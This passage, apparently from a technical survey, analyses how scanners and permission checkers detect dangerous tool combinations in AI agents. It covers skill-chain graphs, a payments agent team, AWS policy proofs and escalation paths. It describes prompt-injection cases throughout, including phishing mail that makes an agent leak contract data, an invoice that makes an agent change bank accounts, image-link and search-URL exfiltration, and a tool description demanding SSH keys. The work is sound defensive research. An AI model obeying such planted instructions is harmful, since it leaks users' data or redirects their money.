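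Some research systems enforce stricter separation. IsolateGPT runs each application in its own process with its own model and sends all messages through a trusted hub (Alhindi, 2026, *Taming AI Agents with seL4*). In CaMeL, a model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and an interpreter then tracks where each value came from, so a policy can block a payment if the recipient's details came from an email.

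An ordinary agent's configuration rarely shows which tools share a context. A scanner should assume that all of them share one unless the code or the platform proves that their contexts are separate.

### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs and Snyk announced toxic flow analysis in separate posts in July 2025. It scores the dangerous sequences in a flow graph of an agent's possible tool calls. The graph includes properties such as each tool's trustworthiness, the sensitivity of its data and whether it can send data out. According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the analysis can use both the agent's configuration and data recorded while agents run in production.

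Neither announcement explains when an edge connects two tools, how a tool gets its properties, or how the software calculates a score, and neither reports a test of accuracy. The missing definition of an edge matters most. Invariant Labs argues that an agent may use any combination of its tools. If the graph therefore connects every tool to every other, the analysis is a union check with a score added. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* likewise treats an environment as exposed once all three trifecta conditions occur together in one flow.

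Production data could help rank the routes, but a route's absence from that data is a poor reason to delete it, because an attack may well use a sequence of tools that the agent has never needed in normal work.

One possible score comes from Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. They define the risk of a path π in a task h as

r(π, h) = a(π, h) × q(π, h)

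where a is the probability that the agent follows the path and q is the probability that it then causes harm. Nobody can read either probability from a configuration, and labels are a poor substitute, as Zhao and colleagues' ten tool chains showed.

Xie and colleagues also found that a path can be dangerous without carrying a secret or an explicit instruction. In one of their tests, advice and audit findings from an earlier skill raised the share of risky requests the agent approved from 15.7% to 27.0%.

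AgentFlow defines the edges of its graph and has published measurements. It reads Python code written with five common agent frameworks and looks for routes from a prompt, through an agent, into the arguments of a sensitive tool. Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 projects. It reported 4,357 findings across 238 of them (4.4%), or about 18 per flagged project.

The researchers checked 100 findings and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 false positives, the route was real but the label at its end was wrong, so better labels would have removed most of the false warnings. For example, AgentFlow had treated some database tools as dangerous although they could only read data. The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no findings, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. The main causes were tools that a program attaches while it runs and developers' own wrappers around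 commands.

### KnotScryer's four handoff conditions

In a skill marketplace, nobody knows which skills a user will install together, and there are too many pairs for people to review. SkillReact compares the labels of each pair. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents KnotScryer, which looks for routes between skills instead.

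The attacker in their model can't publish skills or change the user's request, but can plant text where a skill will read it. In one example, a skill for inspecting GitLab projects reads a public issue. Instructions in the issue lead the agent to a second skill, which installs and runs a project of the attacker's choice.

KnotScryer first summarises each skill's inputs, outputs and effects, and records the passage in the skill's files that supports each entry. It then draws an edge from an output o of one skill to an input i of another only if four conditions hold:

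(o, i) is an edge ⇔ Compatible(o, i) ∧ Observable(o) ∧ Controllable(i) ∧ Evidenced(o, i)

- Compatible: the input accepts the output's type of data. A table lists the allowed conversions, such as using a web address as text.
- Observable: the agent can see the output, for example as a tool result or a file in its workspace. A private log that the agent never sees doesn't qualify.
- Controllable: the agent can supply the input, for example as a command argument. An input that requires a login token the agent doesn't have fails this condition.
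- Evidenced: passages from both skills support the claims that the output is observable and the input controllable.

The path check gave the same result as the union check in the office assistant because every tool's output enters the context and the model can fill in every tool's input. Observable and Controllable test these two assumptions for each pair of skills. If either is false, the pair has no edge, even if both skills share a context. The compatibility condition is harder to justify because a model can convert almost any text into another form, such as by writing private data into a web address.

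Many edges are harmless, such as one from a document reader to a summariser. KnotScryer therefore searches the graph for routes that break one of four policies.

| Policy | Where the route starts | What it must not reach | What makes it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Private or secret data | An unauthorised network send | Sanitisation, declassification or explicit authorisation |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content from the internet or a third party | The agent's context or task execution | Sanitisation or a separate context |
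| Code execution | Code or commands | A shell or the agent's task execution | Explicit authorisation |
| Fact poisoning | Manipulative content | Memory, configuration or other lasting state | Sanitisation or authorisation to write |

The search updates a state as it follows each route. Under the data exfiltration policy, the state becomes "tracking" when the route leaves a private output and "propagation" when the data reaches another skill's input. An unauthorised network send changes it to "violation". If the route passes through sanitisation or explicit authorisation first, the state becomes "safe" and the search abandons that branch. KnotScryer also limits the length of routes, the number of results per policy and the number of edges from each output, which keeps the search manageable but can make it miss violations.

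A program then replays each route with an artificial marker to confirm that nothing blocks it before the end. Next, a language model judges whether a single plausible task could connect the skills. The model can reject or downgrade a chain, but it can't add one.

### What KnotScryer found and missed

Li and colleagues ran KnotScryer on 13,598 skills that the marketplace ClawHub had labelled clean, and it reported 612 dangerous chains. They attacked every chain on an isolated network, using three agent frameworks and three models. They allowed up to two tries for each combination and counted a chain as exploited if either worked. On average, 79.2% of the attacks succeeded. Cisco's scanner, which examines skills one at a time, had labelled every skill safe in 84 of the chains.

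The success rate depended heavily on the framework. With GPT-5.5, it was 96.9% in OpenCode but 51.1% in OpenClaw. OpenClaw sends some skill calls through a gateway and blocks certain network requests, which may explain part of the difference. A framework can block edges that appear usable from the skills' files alone.

In a more realistic test, the agent had one skill for reading Outlook mail and another for sending email to anyone. The user asked it to check the inbox and handle whatever was needed. The inbox contained a phishing message requesting the audit-related mail, and the agent sent the attacker contract amounts and vendor names. When the researchers uninstalled the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent refused to send the data. The phishing message named the sending skill, so the attacker had to know what the user had installed.

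Li and colleagues also compared KnotScryer with two simpler methods, using the model GLM-5.1:

| Method | When it links two skills | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| KnotScryer | All four handoff conditions hold | 85.6% |
| Graph-only search | Their data types are compatible | 18.2% |
| Tag matching | One has a source label and the other a sink label | 16.5% |

KnotScryer's findings are clearly more likely to be exploitable than the simpler methods', but the samples differ. KnotScryer's rate comes from the 612 chains in the full collection. The simpler methods ran only on the 1,062 most popular skills, and the researchers tested 500 random candidates from each method. On those popular skills, KnotScryer found 13 chains, all of which worked in at least one framework.

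The same figures suggest that KnotScryer misses many exploitable chains. Tag matching produced 829,462 links among the popular skills. In OpenCode, where tag matching did worst, 1.6% of the sampled links were exploitable. At that rate, about 13,000 of the links would be exploitable, or about a thousand for each chain that KnotScryer found. A test without the Observable condition also suggests that KnotScryer misses chains. It reported 126 chains in that test, and 40.0% of the attacks on them succeeded, equivalent to about 50 working chains per framework. Li and colleagues make no claim about recall, because nobody knows the full set of exploitable chains.

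KnotScryer therefore suits a marketplace that needs a short list of serious combinations to warn users about. For one agent with a few dozen tools, the union check is the safer choice because it misses fewer hazards, and a person can easily review a single finding.

### A team that breaks the Rule of Two

A path check can also cover a whole team of agents. Alhindi built a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. The team runs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Each agent and tool is a separate program that can contact another only through a connection the developer defined before the system started.

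| Agent | Job | Rule of Two properties |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Reads suppliers' mail | Untrusted input |
| Invoice | Compares invoices with orders and receipts | Private data, power to change state |
| Coordinator | Assigns work and manages the bank's list of payees | Private data, power to change state |
| Approval | Approves payments | Private data, power to change state |
| Payment | Makes payments | Private data, power to change state |

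No single agent has all three properties, so each one follows the rule. But the email agent passes text to the invoice agent, which passes text to the coordinator. The invoice agent also writes notes in a shared ledger that the approval and payment agents read. Text from a supplier can therefore reach every agent on the team.

Alhindi's check has the same form as the trifecta query, with the power to change state in place of an outbound channel. The team breaks the rule if it has an agent a such that

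a ∈ R(untrusted input) ∩ R(private data), and a can change state

Four of the five agents meet this condition. The email agent doesn't, because it can't change anything.

To test the prediction, Alhindi put a malicious invoice in the team's mailbox. It appeared to come from a real supplier and contained instructions for AI assistants to replace the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs with the model gpt-4o-mini, the instructions reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account seven times. In one of those runs it also changed the accounts of two other suppliers. The attacker received no money, because the team had approved the invoices with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

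The repair replaces the email agent with an extractor, a small parser that contains no model. The extractor returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed.

A union check on each agent would have passed the original team. A union check on the whole team would have flagged both versions, because the repaired team still has an untrusted inbox, access to private records and the ability to make payments. The path check flags only the original version.

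This result depends on the extractor returning only checked fields, which is why the check treats its output as safe. If the supplier field accepted any text, a sender could put an instruction there, so the parser should compare the name with a list of known suppliers. The repair also works only when a team needs a few fixed fields. If the agents must summarise customers' messages, the developer must cut other edges, for example by removing private data or the power to act from every agent that the messages can reach.

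Most scanners build their graph from files that nothing enforces. Alhindi's graph comes from the same specification that the kernel enforces, so an agent can't use a connection that the check didn't cover. The drawback is that the team's structure has to be fixed in advance.

The kernel also can't check whether a permitted call is right. Alhindi tested this on part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Limiting each agent to the functions its task needed reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 7%. The attacks that still succeeded all used permitted functions, and about half used the payment function to send money to the attacker. Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's solutions, so a developer who has to choose them before knowing the task would probably grant more.

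### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

The payments team is an example of the general result that Cosimo Spera proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Spera writes a danger that needs two ingredients as

{u₁, u₂} → f

A system with both u₁ and u₂ can reach the forbidden capability f, but a system with only one of them can't. An ordinary edge starts from a single node, so a graph needs an extra node that stands for "both" to represent this requirement. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known about this effect for decades, and presents the paper's contribution as a precise account of it for AI agents.

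The trifecta is a joint requirement of this kind, so a path check can't look only for a route from untrusted input to an outbound channel. That search would flag an agent that reads web pages and sends mail but has no private data. Using the intersection R(untrusted input) ∩ R(private data) ensures that both reach the same context.

Joint requirements are common in agents' work. Spera found at least one in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks. An automatic rule identified the joint requirements in the larger benchmark, and two people checked a 10% sample. The figure includes harmless requirements, such as needing both a flight and a hotel booking before issuing an itinerary, so it doesn't measure how often agents are dangerous.

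Spera also shows how to check a group of agents without analysing it from scratch each time. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain such a set. An organisation can list these sets once and compare each new group with the list, although a large system may have very many of them. Pooling assumes that the agents can combine their capabilities. If two agents have no connection, not even through a shared file or ledger, the comparison may flag a danger that they can't create. The permission graph can then show that no route exists.

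## What cloud permission analyzers can prove

Most edges in a permission graph come from a scanner's interpretation of descriptions and code. Cloud permissions allow firmer conclusions because the provider publishes the rules for deciding each request and enforces them itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers tools that can prove what these rules allow. These tools can analyse the permissions of an agent running on AWS just as they would those of any other program.

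### Several policies for one request

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of a cloud platform that controls who may do what. As in Cedar, each request to AWS has a principal, an action, a resource and a context, which can include the caller's network address. Both systems permit a request only if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. AWS calls these rules statements.

Programs usually act through a role, which is an identity with its own permissions that other principals can take on temporarily. Suppose Dana's company moves the office assistant to AWS, stores the documents in a bucket (a storage container) and gives the assistant a role. When the assistant requests a contract, several kinds of policy can affect the decision:

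| Policy | Attached to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | The assistant's role | Grants permissions to the role |
| Resource policy | The bucket | Grants access to the bucket |
| Permissions boundary | The assistant's role | Sets a maximum for the role |
| Organisation policies | The company's accounts | Set a maximum for the accounts' users, roles and resources |

The effective permission is what remains once AWS has applied all of them. As AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains, identity and resource policies in the same account add up, while boundaries and organisation policies can only restrict the result. For a typical role, the set of permitted requests is

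E = ((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ O) \ D

where I, R, B and O are the sets that the identity policies, resource policies, boundary and organisation policies allow, and D contains every request that any policy denies.

An engineer who reads only the role's own policy can therefore underestimate or overestimate what the assistant can access. That policy may not mention the contracts, yet the assistant can read them if the bucket's policy names its role. Or the role's policy may allow access to every bucket while an organisation policy blocks it. The formula also has exceptions. If a bucket's policy names a role's current session instead of the role, the boundary doesn't limit that grant (AWS, 2025). If the bucket belongs to another account, policies in both accounts have to allow the request.

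### One policy worked by hand

In 2018, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, presented Zelkova, which checks AWS policies by the same solver method as Cedar's compiler. One of their examples is a university bucket called `cs240`, which contains an exam and its answers. In simplified form, its policy is:

```text
allow  anyone    getObject  cs240/*
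deny   students  getObject  cs240/Answer.pdf
```

`getObject` is the action for reading a file. With p for the principal, a for the action and r for the resource, the two statements become:

Y₀: a = getObject ∧ r matches cs240/*

Y₁: a = getObject ∧ p = students ∧ r = cs240/Answer.pdf

The policy permits a request if the first formula is true and the second is false, so the whole policy is Y₀ ∧ ¬Y₁.

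Suppose the university trusts only students and teaching assistants:

T: p = students ∨ p = tas

To find out whether the policy allows anyone else in, a solver looks for values of p, a and r that make this formula true:

Y₀ ∧ ¬Y₁ ∧ ¬T

In one solution, a visitor reads `cs240/ClassRoster.pdf`. Y₀ is true because the file is in the bucket. Y₁ is false because the visitor isn't a student, and T is false because the visitor is neither a student nor a teaching assistant. The policy's author probably wanted only to keep the answers from students, but the first statement opened the whole bucket to the public.

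A safer policy lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both files. Each of its statements requires p = students or p = tas, which contradicts ¬T, so the solver finds no solution. This proves that the policy gives nobody else access.

Real policies are harder to analyze because they contain wildcards, address ranges and conditions. No known method handles wildcards efficiently in the worst case, but Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova returns "unknown" when its solvers run out of time or a policy contains something it doesn't support.

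A solver can also catch mistakes that a text search would miss. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue, both of which appear to accept messages from only one source. The second uses the operator `ForAllValues`, which requires the source to match only if the request names one. Anyone can therefore write to that queue by leaving the source out, and if an agent reads from the queue, a stranger's text can enter the agent's context.

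The proof is about the formula, so it holds in practice only if AWS decides requests the way the formula describes. AWS has also applied formal verification to the engine that makes these decisions, which runs a billion times per second. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (2025) describes the four-year effort to rebuild it.

### Whom a policy trusts

The university example needed a list of trusted people, and most customers never write one. S3 Block Public Access, a safeguard for AWS storage buckets, infers the list from the policy itself. According to AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access*, the safeguard first identifies the entities the policy could sensibly trust, such as a particular account or organisation. It then rejects the policy as public if anyone else has access.

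Whether a policy is public doesn't depend on how many people have access. A policy that admits everyone in one named organisation isn't public, even if that includes hundreds of thousands of users. AWS gives an example of a policy that is public even though it requires the caller to be called Alice, belong to the finance department, be part of some organisation, use two-factor authentication and connect from a certain private network address. A stranger can meet all of these requirements by creating a user called Alice in their own account and setting up a private network with that address.

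A restriction is useful only if outsiders can't satisfy it at will. Engineers can apply the same test to an agent's filters. For example, a rule that accepts mail from anyone whose display name is "Dana" gives no protection, because senders choose their own display names.

*Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes the analysis behind this safeguard, which checks millions of policies every day. Defining trust still requires judgement in some cases. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) notes that treating each IP address as a separate trusted entity can make a policy look public.

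### Findings about who has access

Zelkova gives yes-or-no answers, so it helps only people who know what to ask. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, therefore replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?" AWS built IAM Access Analyzer on this method and launched it in December 2019.

Their example policy has three statements. It allows requests from networks A and B, allows requests from organisation 2, and denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. Sorting the possible requests by network and organisation gives nine cases:

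| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Network B | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

Access Analyzer starts with the broadest possible finding, "anyone from anywhere", and splits it whenever narrower findings cover all the access it describes. This produces three findings, which are shorter than a list of the five allowed cases: network A has access, organisation 2 has access, and organisation 1 has access from network B.

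These findings cover every request the policy allows, so an owner who accepts all three has accepted the whole policy. The second finding is slightly too broad, because organisation 2 has no access from network B. An exact version would need an exception, which would make it harder to read.

Backes and colleagues tested the method on 165 policies, each with at least ten possible findings. For 64% of them, it cut the list of findings to at most a fifth of its possible length. The average time per finding was under 430 milliseconds for all but one policy. The test did not measure whether owners understood the findings or acted on them.

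To use Access Analyzer, a customer chooses an account or an organisation as the "zone of trust". AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that the service reports each resource policy that gives access to someone outside this zone. The owner then removes the access or, if it is intended, archives the finding.

This wording leaves less to argue about than a verdict such as "this bucket is insecure", because people can disagree about how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. If the finding is "account 111122223333 can read this bucket", the owner can check it against the policy and then only has to decide whether the access is intended, which the owner usually knows best. Agent scanners could report findings the same way, for example "this agent can read the contracts folder and send mail to any address". Backes and colleagues didn't measure how often owners challenged a finding,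 so whether this wording reduces disputes is an open question.

A finding of this kind means that the policy allows access, whether or not anyone has used it. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the analysis of external access doesn't cover access logs or the users and policies in the outside account, so there can be a finding even if no user in that account could open the bucket today. In the rare cases where the analysis can't determine whether an outsider has access, AWS prefers a false positive to a missed risk.

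The external analysis has an important gap for agents, because their roles normally belong to the company's own account and are therefore inside the zone of trust. If someone lets an assistant read the payroll bucket, the analysis reports nothing. In June 2025, AWS closed part of this gap with internal access findings, which show the users and roles inside an organisation that can reach selected resources (AWS, 2025). This analysis combines the identity, resource, boundary and organisation policies, but it doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles, and customers pay for each resource they monitor.

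Access Analyzer can take about 30 minutes to examine a changed policy, and some changes wait up to a day for the next periodic scan, which is too late for a check before deployment. AWS also offers custom policy checks that an engineer can run beforehand. These can show whether a new version of a policy grants more access than the old one or allows any action from a list of critical actions.

### Chains that lead to administrator rights

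Some permissions let their holder obtain others. A role that can edit its own policy can make itself an administrator. So can a role that can create a cloud function, assign an administrator role to it and run it. A list of a role's current permissions may therefore greatly understate what an attacker could do with the role.

Graph tools look for such chains. *Principal Mapper* (PMapper) draws a node for each user and role in an AWS account, and an edge from one to another if the first can act as the second. When an engineer asks whether a user can read a bucket, PMapper checks that user and every user or role that user can reach. Version 1.1.0 added support for organisation policies (NCC Group, *Tool Release Principal Mapper v1.1.0 Update*).

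A graph of existing roles can still miss an attack that creates a new one. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, give an example with two departments. The bucket `classified` admits only roles from department 1. An administrator in department 2 can manage that department's roles but can't change its own. An attacker who steals this administrator's credentials can read the bucket in five steps:

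1. Create a new role in department 2.
2. Give the new role full control over storage buckets.
3. Take on the new role.
4. Delete the policy that protects `classified`.
5. Read the files.

Each step changes which actions are possible next, and the fourth removes a denial. Shevrin and Margalit therefore use model checking, which searches the possible sequences of actions and updates the permissions after each action. On a laptop, their program found planted attacks of up to five steps within 40 seconds in single accounts with 200 to 700 resources. Finding a two-step attack across 80 accounts took about six and a half minutes.

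A bank's cloud security team also used the program on about 100 accounts before those accounts went into production. The team ran 141 searches, such as whether an attacker could read a certain bucket, and 99 of them found at least one path. About 60% of the paths had only one step, and some of those belonged to people who were supposed to have access. One path existed because someone had copied a policy from another account and left the old account number in a deny statement, so the statement blocked nobody.

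All the paths were technically correct, but Shevrin and Margalit estimate that only about half needed fixing. Even that may be too high, because they count every path of two or more steps as a problem. Proving that a path gives access therefore doesn't establish that the risk is worth fixing. Changing one policy was usually enough to remove most of the paths to a target.

The model covers only the escalation methods that the researchers programmed, so it can miss others. It also doesn't handle some conditions, such as a rule that admits only certain network addresses. It treats these as if they won't stop the attacker, so it can report paths that don't work in practice. The 42 searches that found nothing went only ten steps deep, so they don't rule out longer attacks.

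Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*, a September 2021 comparison of four open-source permission analyzers, found that none fully handled conditions. One ignored deny statements, which causes false positives. Another examined each policy separately, so it missed privilege escalations that need one permission from each of two policies. Reviewing an agent's skills one at a time can miss dangerous combinations for the same reason.

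It is also hard to measure how much these tools miss. PMapper found 22 of 31 basic escalation paths in Bishop Fox's test. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (April 2026) reported that a slightly newer version found only 14 of 32 paths in the same company's collection. The two tests disagree even on simple cases, such as creating an access key for another user. The 2026 test searched each tool's output for certain names, a method its author acknowledges is unreliable. The author also develops a competing tool. According to the same article, Datadog Security Labs found that 27 of 65 documented paths went undetected by every open-source tool it evaluated.

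Some disagreements come from different ideas of what a tool should report. Suppose a user can attach an administrator policy to a role but can't take on that role. The author's tool, cloud-audit, reports nothing because the user gains no power, while Prowler, another scanner, flags the permission. That warning could still matter if someone later lets the user take on the role.

Commercial tools now do much of the same analysis. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) announced an extension of BloodHound Enterprise, a product that maps attack paths through company accounts. The extension models more than 20 types of AWS resource and over 150 kinds of relationship between them. SpecterOps states that false positives are "near zero" but gives no supporting data.

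### Permissions that nobody uses

Access Analyzer can also report roles, passwords, access keys and permissions that nobody has used for a chosen number of days. This is useful for agents because developers often grant broad access while they are still deciding what an agent needs. If the office assistant is allowed to read every document but has opened only the price list in three months, its owner can probably remove its access to the others. AWS can generate a policy from the actions in an agent's activity log.

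Usage logs are weaker evidence than a proof about access. An agent that prepares a yearly report will appear not to need its permissions for most of the year. Permissions that are used daily can also be dangerous. The office assistant uses all three of its tools every morning, so an analysis of unused permissions would leave the lethal trifecta in place. It can only reduce the amount of private data that an attacker could reach. If an attack occurred while AWS was recording the log, the generated policy may also permit the attacker's actions.

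### What an agent's credentials prove

AWS applies the same policies to a request whether a person, an ordinary program or a hijacked agent makes it. The agent's credentials therefore limit what it can do in the cloud. If the office assistant's role can read only the price list, a hidden instruction to fetch a contract through that role will fail, even if `read_file` has a misleading description or the model follows every instruction it reads.

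To calculate the limit, an engineer has to include every identity that the agent can use or obtain. Let K be the set of these identities and E(k) the effective permissions of identity k. Then

cloud requests that the agent can make ⊆ ⋃ E(k), for all k in K

Leaving out an identity makes the limit too low. A remote MCP server may use its own role, in which case the agent's role doesn't limit what the server does. Roles the agent can reach through escalation also belong in K. Shevrin and Margalit describe how someone with command-line access to an AWS virtual machine can request the credentials of the machine's role. If an agent has a shell on such a machine, a scanner should therefore count that role among the agent's identities, even if no tool in the configuration mentions AWS.

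People who create agents can gain permissions in a similar way. The 2026 comparison of scanners includes an escalation through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models and agents. A user who can create a Bedrock agent and assign it a role can use that role's permissions through the agent. Only cloud-audit detected this path, and its author had chosen the test case from the tool's own catalogue. SpecterOps plans to add Bedrock to BloodHound but didn't include it at launch.

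OAuth scopes limit an agent in the same way. A mail token with only the "read mail" scope can't be used to send mail, regardless of what tools the agent has. But scopes are often broad, and many can't be restricted to particular recipients or folders. In the GitHub attack, the token could open all of the user's repositories, so its scope was far too broad to prevent the attack.

Permission analysis can settle part of each trifecta label:

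| Label | What permissions can prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Which cloud data the agent can read | Which of it is confidential |
| Outbound channel | Whether the agent can write to a place that outsiders can read | Web requests and mail through other services |
| Untrusted input | Whether outsiders can write to a place that the agent reads | Whether insiders put outsiders' text there |

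Permission analysis is most conclusive for private data. If no identity in K can read a confidential file and the agent has no other route to it, the agent can't leak it. To check for an outbound channel, the engineer also needs the network settings, because an ordinary web request to an attacker's site doesn't involve AWS permissions.

Untrusted input is the hardest of the three because permissions apply to people and programs, not to text. If a bucket's policy lets outsiders upload files, a checker can safely label the bucket as untrusted. But a bucket that only employees can upload to may also need the label, because an employee may save a supplier's PDF there without noticing the instructions hidden in it. AWS treats this as an upload by an authorised employee and has no record of who wrote the text.

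Permissions also can't distinguish a request Dana wanted from one an attacker caused. If the assistant's role may read the contract, AWS receives the same request in both cases and permits it. A solver can prove that the request is possible, but it can't determine why the model made it, because IAM formulas have no variable for the reason.

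## Hazards that a configuration check misses

A clean scan of an agent's configuration guarantees little, unlike a proof about cloud permissions. The scanner may report nothing because the agent is safe, or because an assumption built into the scanner is false.

### What a sound check would need

A checker is sound for one kind of hazard if it reports every hazard of that kind. Let H(c) be the hazards that can occur when an agent runs with configuration c, and A(c) the hazards that the checker reports. The checker is sound if, for every c,

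H(c) ⊆ A(c)

A checker that is sound for one kind of hazard has 100% recall for that kind. Soundness doesn't limit false positives, so a checker that flags every agent is also sound.

The trifecta rule would be sound under six assumptions:

1. The agent runs with the same tools that the scanner examined.
2. Each tool's labels include everything the tool can do.
3. Information enters and leaves only through those tools.
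4. Nothing harmful remains from earlier sessions.
5. Nobody adds permissions after the check.
6. The agent program enforces its own settings.

Suppose a stranger's text makes the agent leak a secret. By the third and fourth assumptions, the text, the secret and the leak all passed through the agent's tools. The scanner examined those tools and labelled them fully, so the agent has all three labels and the rule reports the agent. The last two assumptions matter when the scanner has removed a label because of a restriction such as a folder limit. Each of the six assumptions can fail in practice.

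### Tools that change after approval

Configuration drift is any difference between the configuration someone checked and the one the agent later runs with. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, describes the "rug pull", in which a server changes its descriptions, code or address after gaining trust. It also reports that current MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

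*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers change. In August 2026, the public MCP registry listed 21,643 servers, 8,900 of which had published more than one version. Among these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address between versions, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these changes are probably harmless, such as a clearer description or a new hosting company. But the registry stores no tool definitions, so it can't show whether the tools also changed. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared tools and found that the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

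A host can store a fingerprint of each approved tool definition and refuse any tool whose definition has changed. Pinning the server's version protects less. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same inputs to tools on 16 servers. In all ten tests from day 22 onward, the same seven tools behaved differently than at the start, although every server still had its original version number. A tool may pass requests to an online service, which can change while the tool's code and definition stay the same.

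### Tools that can do anything

A scanner that gives an unrestricted shell all three labels will flag the trifecta in every agent that has such a shell. But that includes nearly every coding agent, so engineers will want to remove labels where a restriction seems to justify it. Those removals can be wrong. In the Antigravity attack, the block on the file-reading tools looked like protection, but the model got around it by using the shell.

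Restrictions on the shell are also hard to judge. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect. For example, a command can start a background process that keeps running after the tool call ends, or give a job to the system's scheduler. A control that approves the command may be unable to restrict what the process does an hour later.

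### Channels outside the tool list

A chat window can send data out without a tool call. If the model writes an image link, the window may load the image automatically, and the address it requests can contain a secret. The window isn't on the tool list, so the scanner doesn't label it.

The attack on Salesforce's AgentForce used an image in this way. Willison explains that Salesforce restricted where images could come from, but its list of allowed domains still included one whose registration had expired. The researchers registered that domain, and the leaked data appeared in their server's logs. To a checker that read the list, the domain would have looked like one of Salesforce's own.

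A tool on the list can also have a channel that isn't labelled. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram reported that the search tool in Notion's agents accepted web addresses as queries. A PDF contained hidden instructions for the agent to put a client list into an address on the attacker's site and then search for that address. A scanner could easily label a search tool as a source of untrusted input but not as a way to send data out.

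### Memory and later permissions

Saved notes can carry a hidden instruction into a later session, even if Dana has since removed `web_fetch` and the office assistant now passes the trifecta rule. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, planting instructions in memory files such as `CLAUDE.md` that the agent read in a new session. A scanner would need a record of what every earlier session could read to declare such a file safe, and the old configurations may be gone.

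Permissions can grow while an agent works, because a user may approve something that the checked file did not allow. People are poor at judging these requests, as Anthropic's test with planted commands showed. A vendor can also change what a configuration does without anyone editing the file. Willison reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. If a configuration doesn't set a mode, software may now approve actions that a person would have reviewed before.

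### Code that the scanner can't read or trust

Kraishan obtained source code for only 14,353 of the registry's servers, about two-thirds. Another 2,548 pointed to code repositories that no longer existed. Even when the code is published, the operator of a remote server can run a different version. In either case, the scanner has to rely on the tool descriptions, which don't always match the code.

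The agent program can also fail to enforce a correct configuration. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an agent that runs on users' own machines. The project published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, though heavy scrutiny may explain part of that total. The researchers recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of them, and the largest class was authorisation bypass, with 77 advisories. A setting that forbids an action gives little protection if, for example, the program runs a skill's setup script before it checks permissions.

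### A manifest scanner tested on tampered servers

A server's manifest is the list of tools, descriptions and expected inputs that the server sends to the host. King and colleagues measured how well a scanner can detect a malicious server from its manifest alone.

They took 31 real MCP servers and wrote 82 malicious changes to them, imitating an attacker who has taken over a software package. Claude Haiku 4.5, running as an agent in Claude Code, then used the servers. They ran each session in a fresh container and recorded the manifest, the agent's transcript and the calls its tools made to the operating system. Cisco's MCP Scanner checked the manifests with its ten sets of text patterns.

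| Sessions | Number | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| The tampering took effect | 731 | 15.9% |
| All others | 1,140 | 16.3% |

The scanner flagged both groups about equally often, so it did no better than chance. The main reason is that 52 of the 82 changes left the manifest as it was. A tampered server might secretly log requests or read a password file during an ordinary call. No scanner that reads only manifests can detect such changes. Other changes added malicious text to a description, but in words that the scanner's patterns didn't cover. One description claimed that compliance required the agent to read the user's private SSH key before reading any other file.

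Some of the 16.3% may be correct warnings rather than false positives, because the second group includes sessions in which a tampered server was present but its attack never took effect. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and left the scanner's language-model analysis off, so recall could be quite different with other attacks or with that analysis on.

The result also provides little evidence about combination rules, because Cisco's scanner looks for malicious tools and a combination rule applies whether or not a tool is malicious. The full study had another 2,068 sessions with no MCP server to scan. In the attacks among these, the instructions came from a file, a web page, stored memory or the user's own prompt. A combination rule could have flagged the agent's access to outside content and a shell, but it would also have flagged harmless sessions with the same tools.

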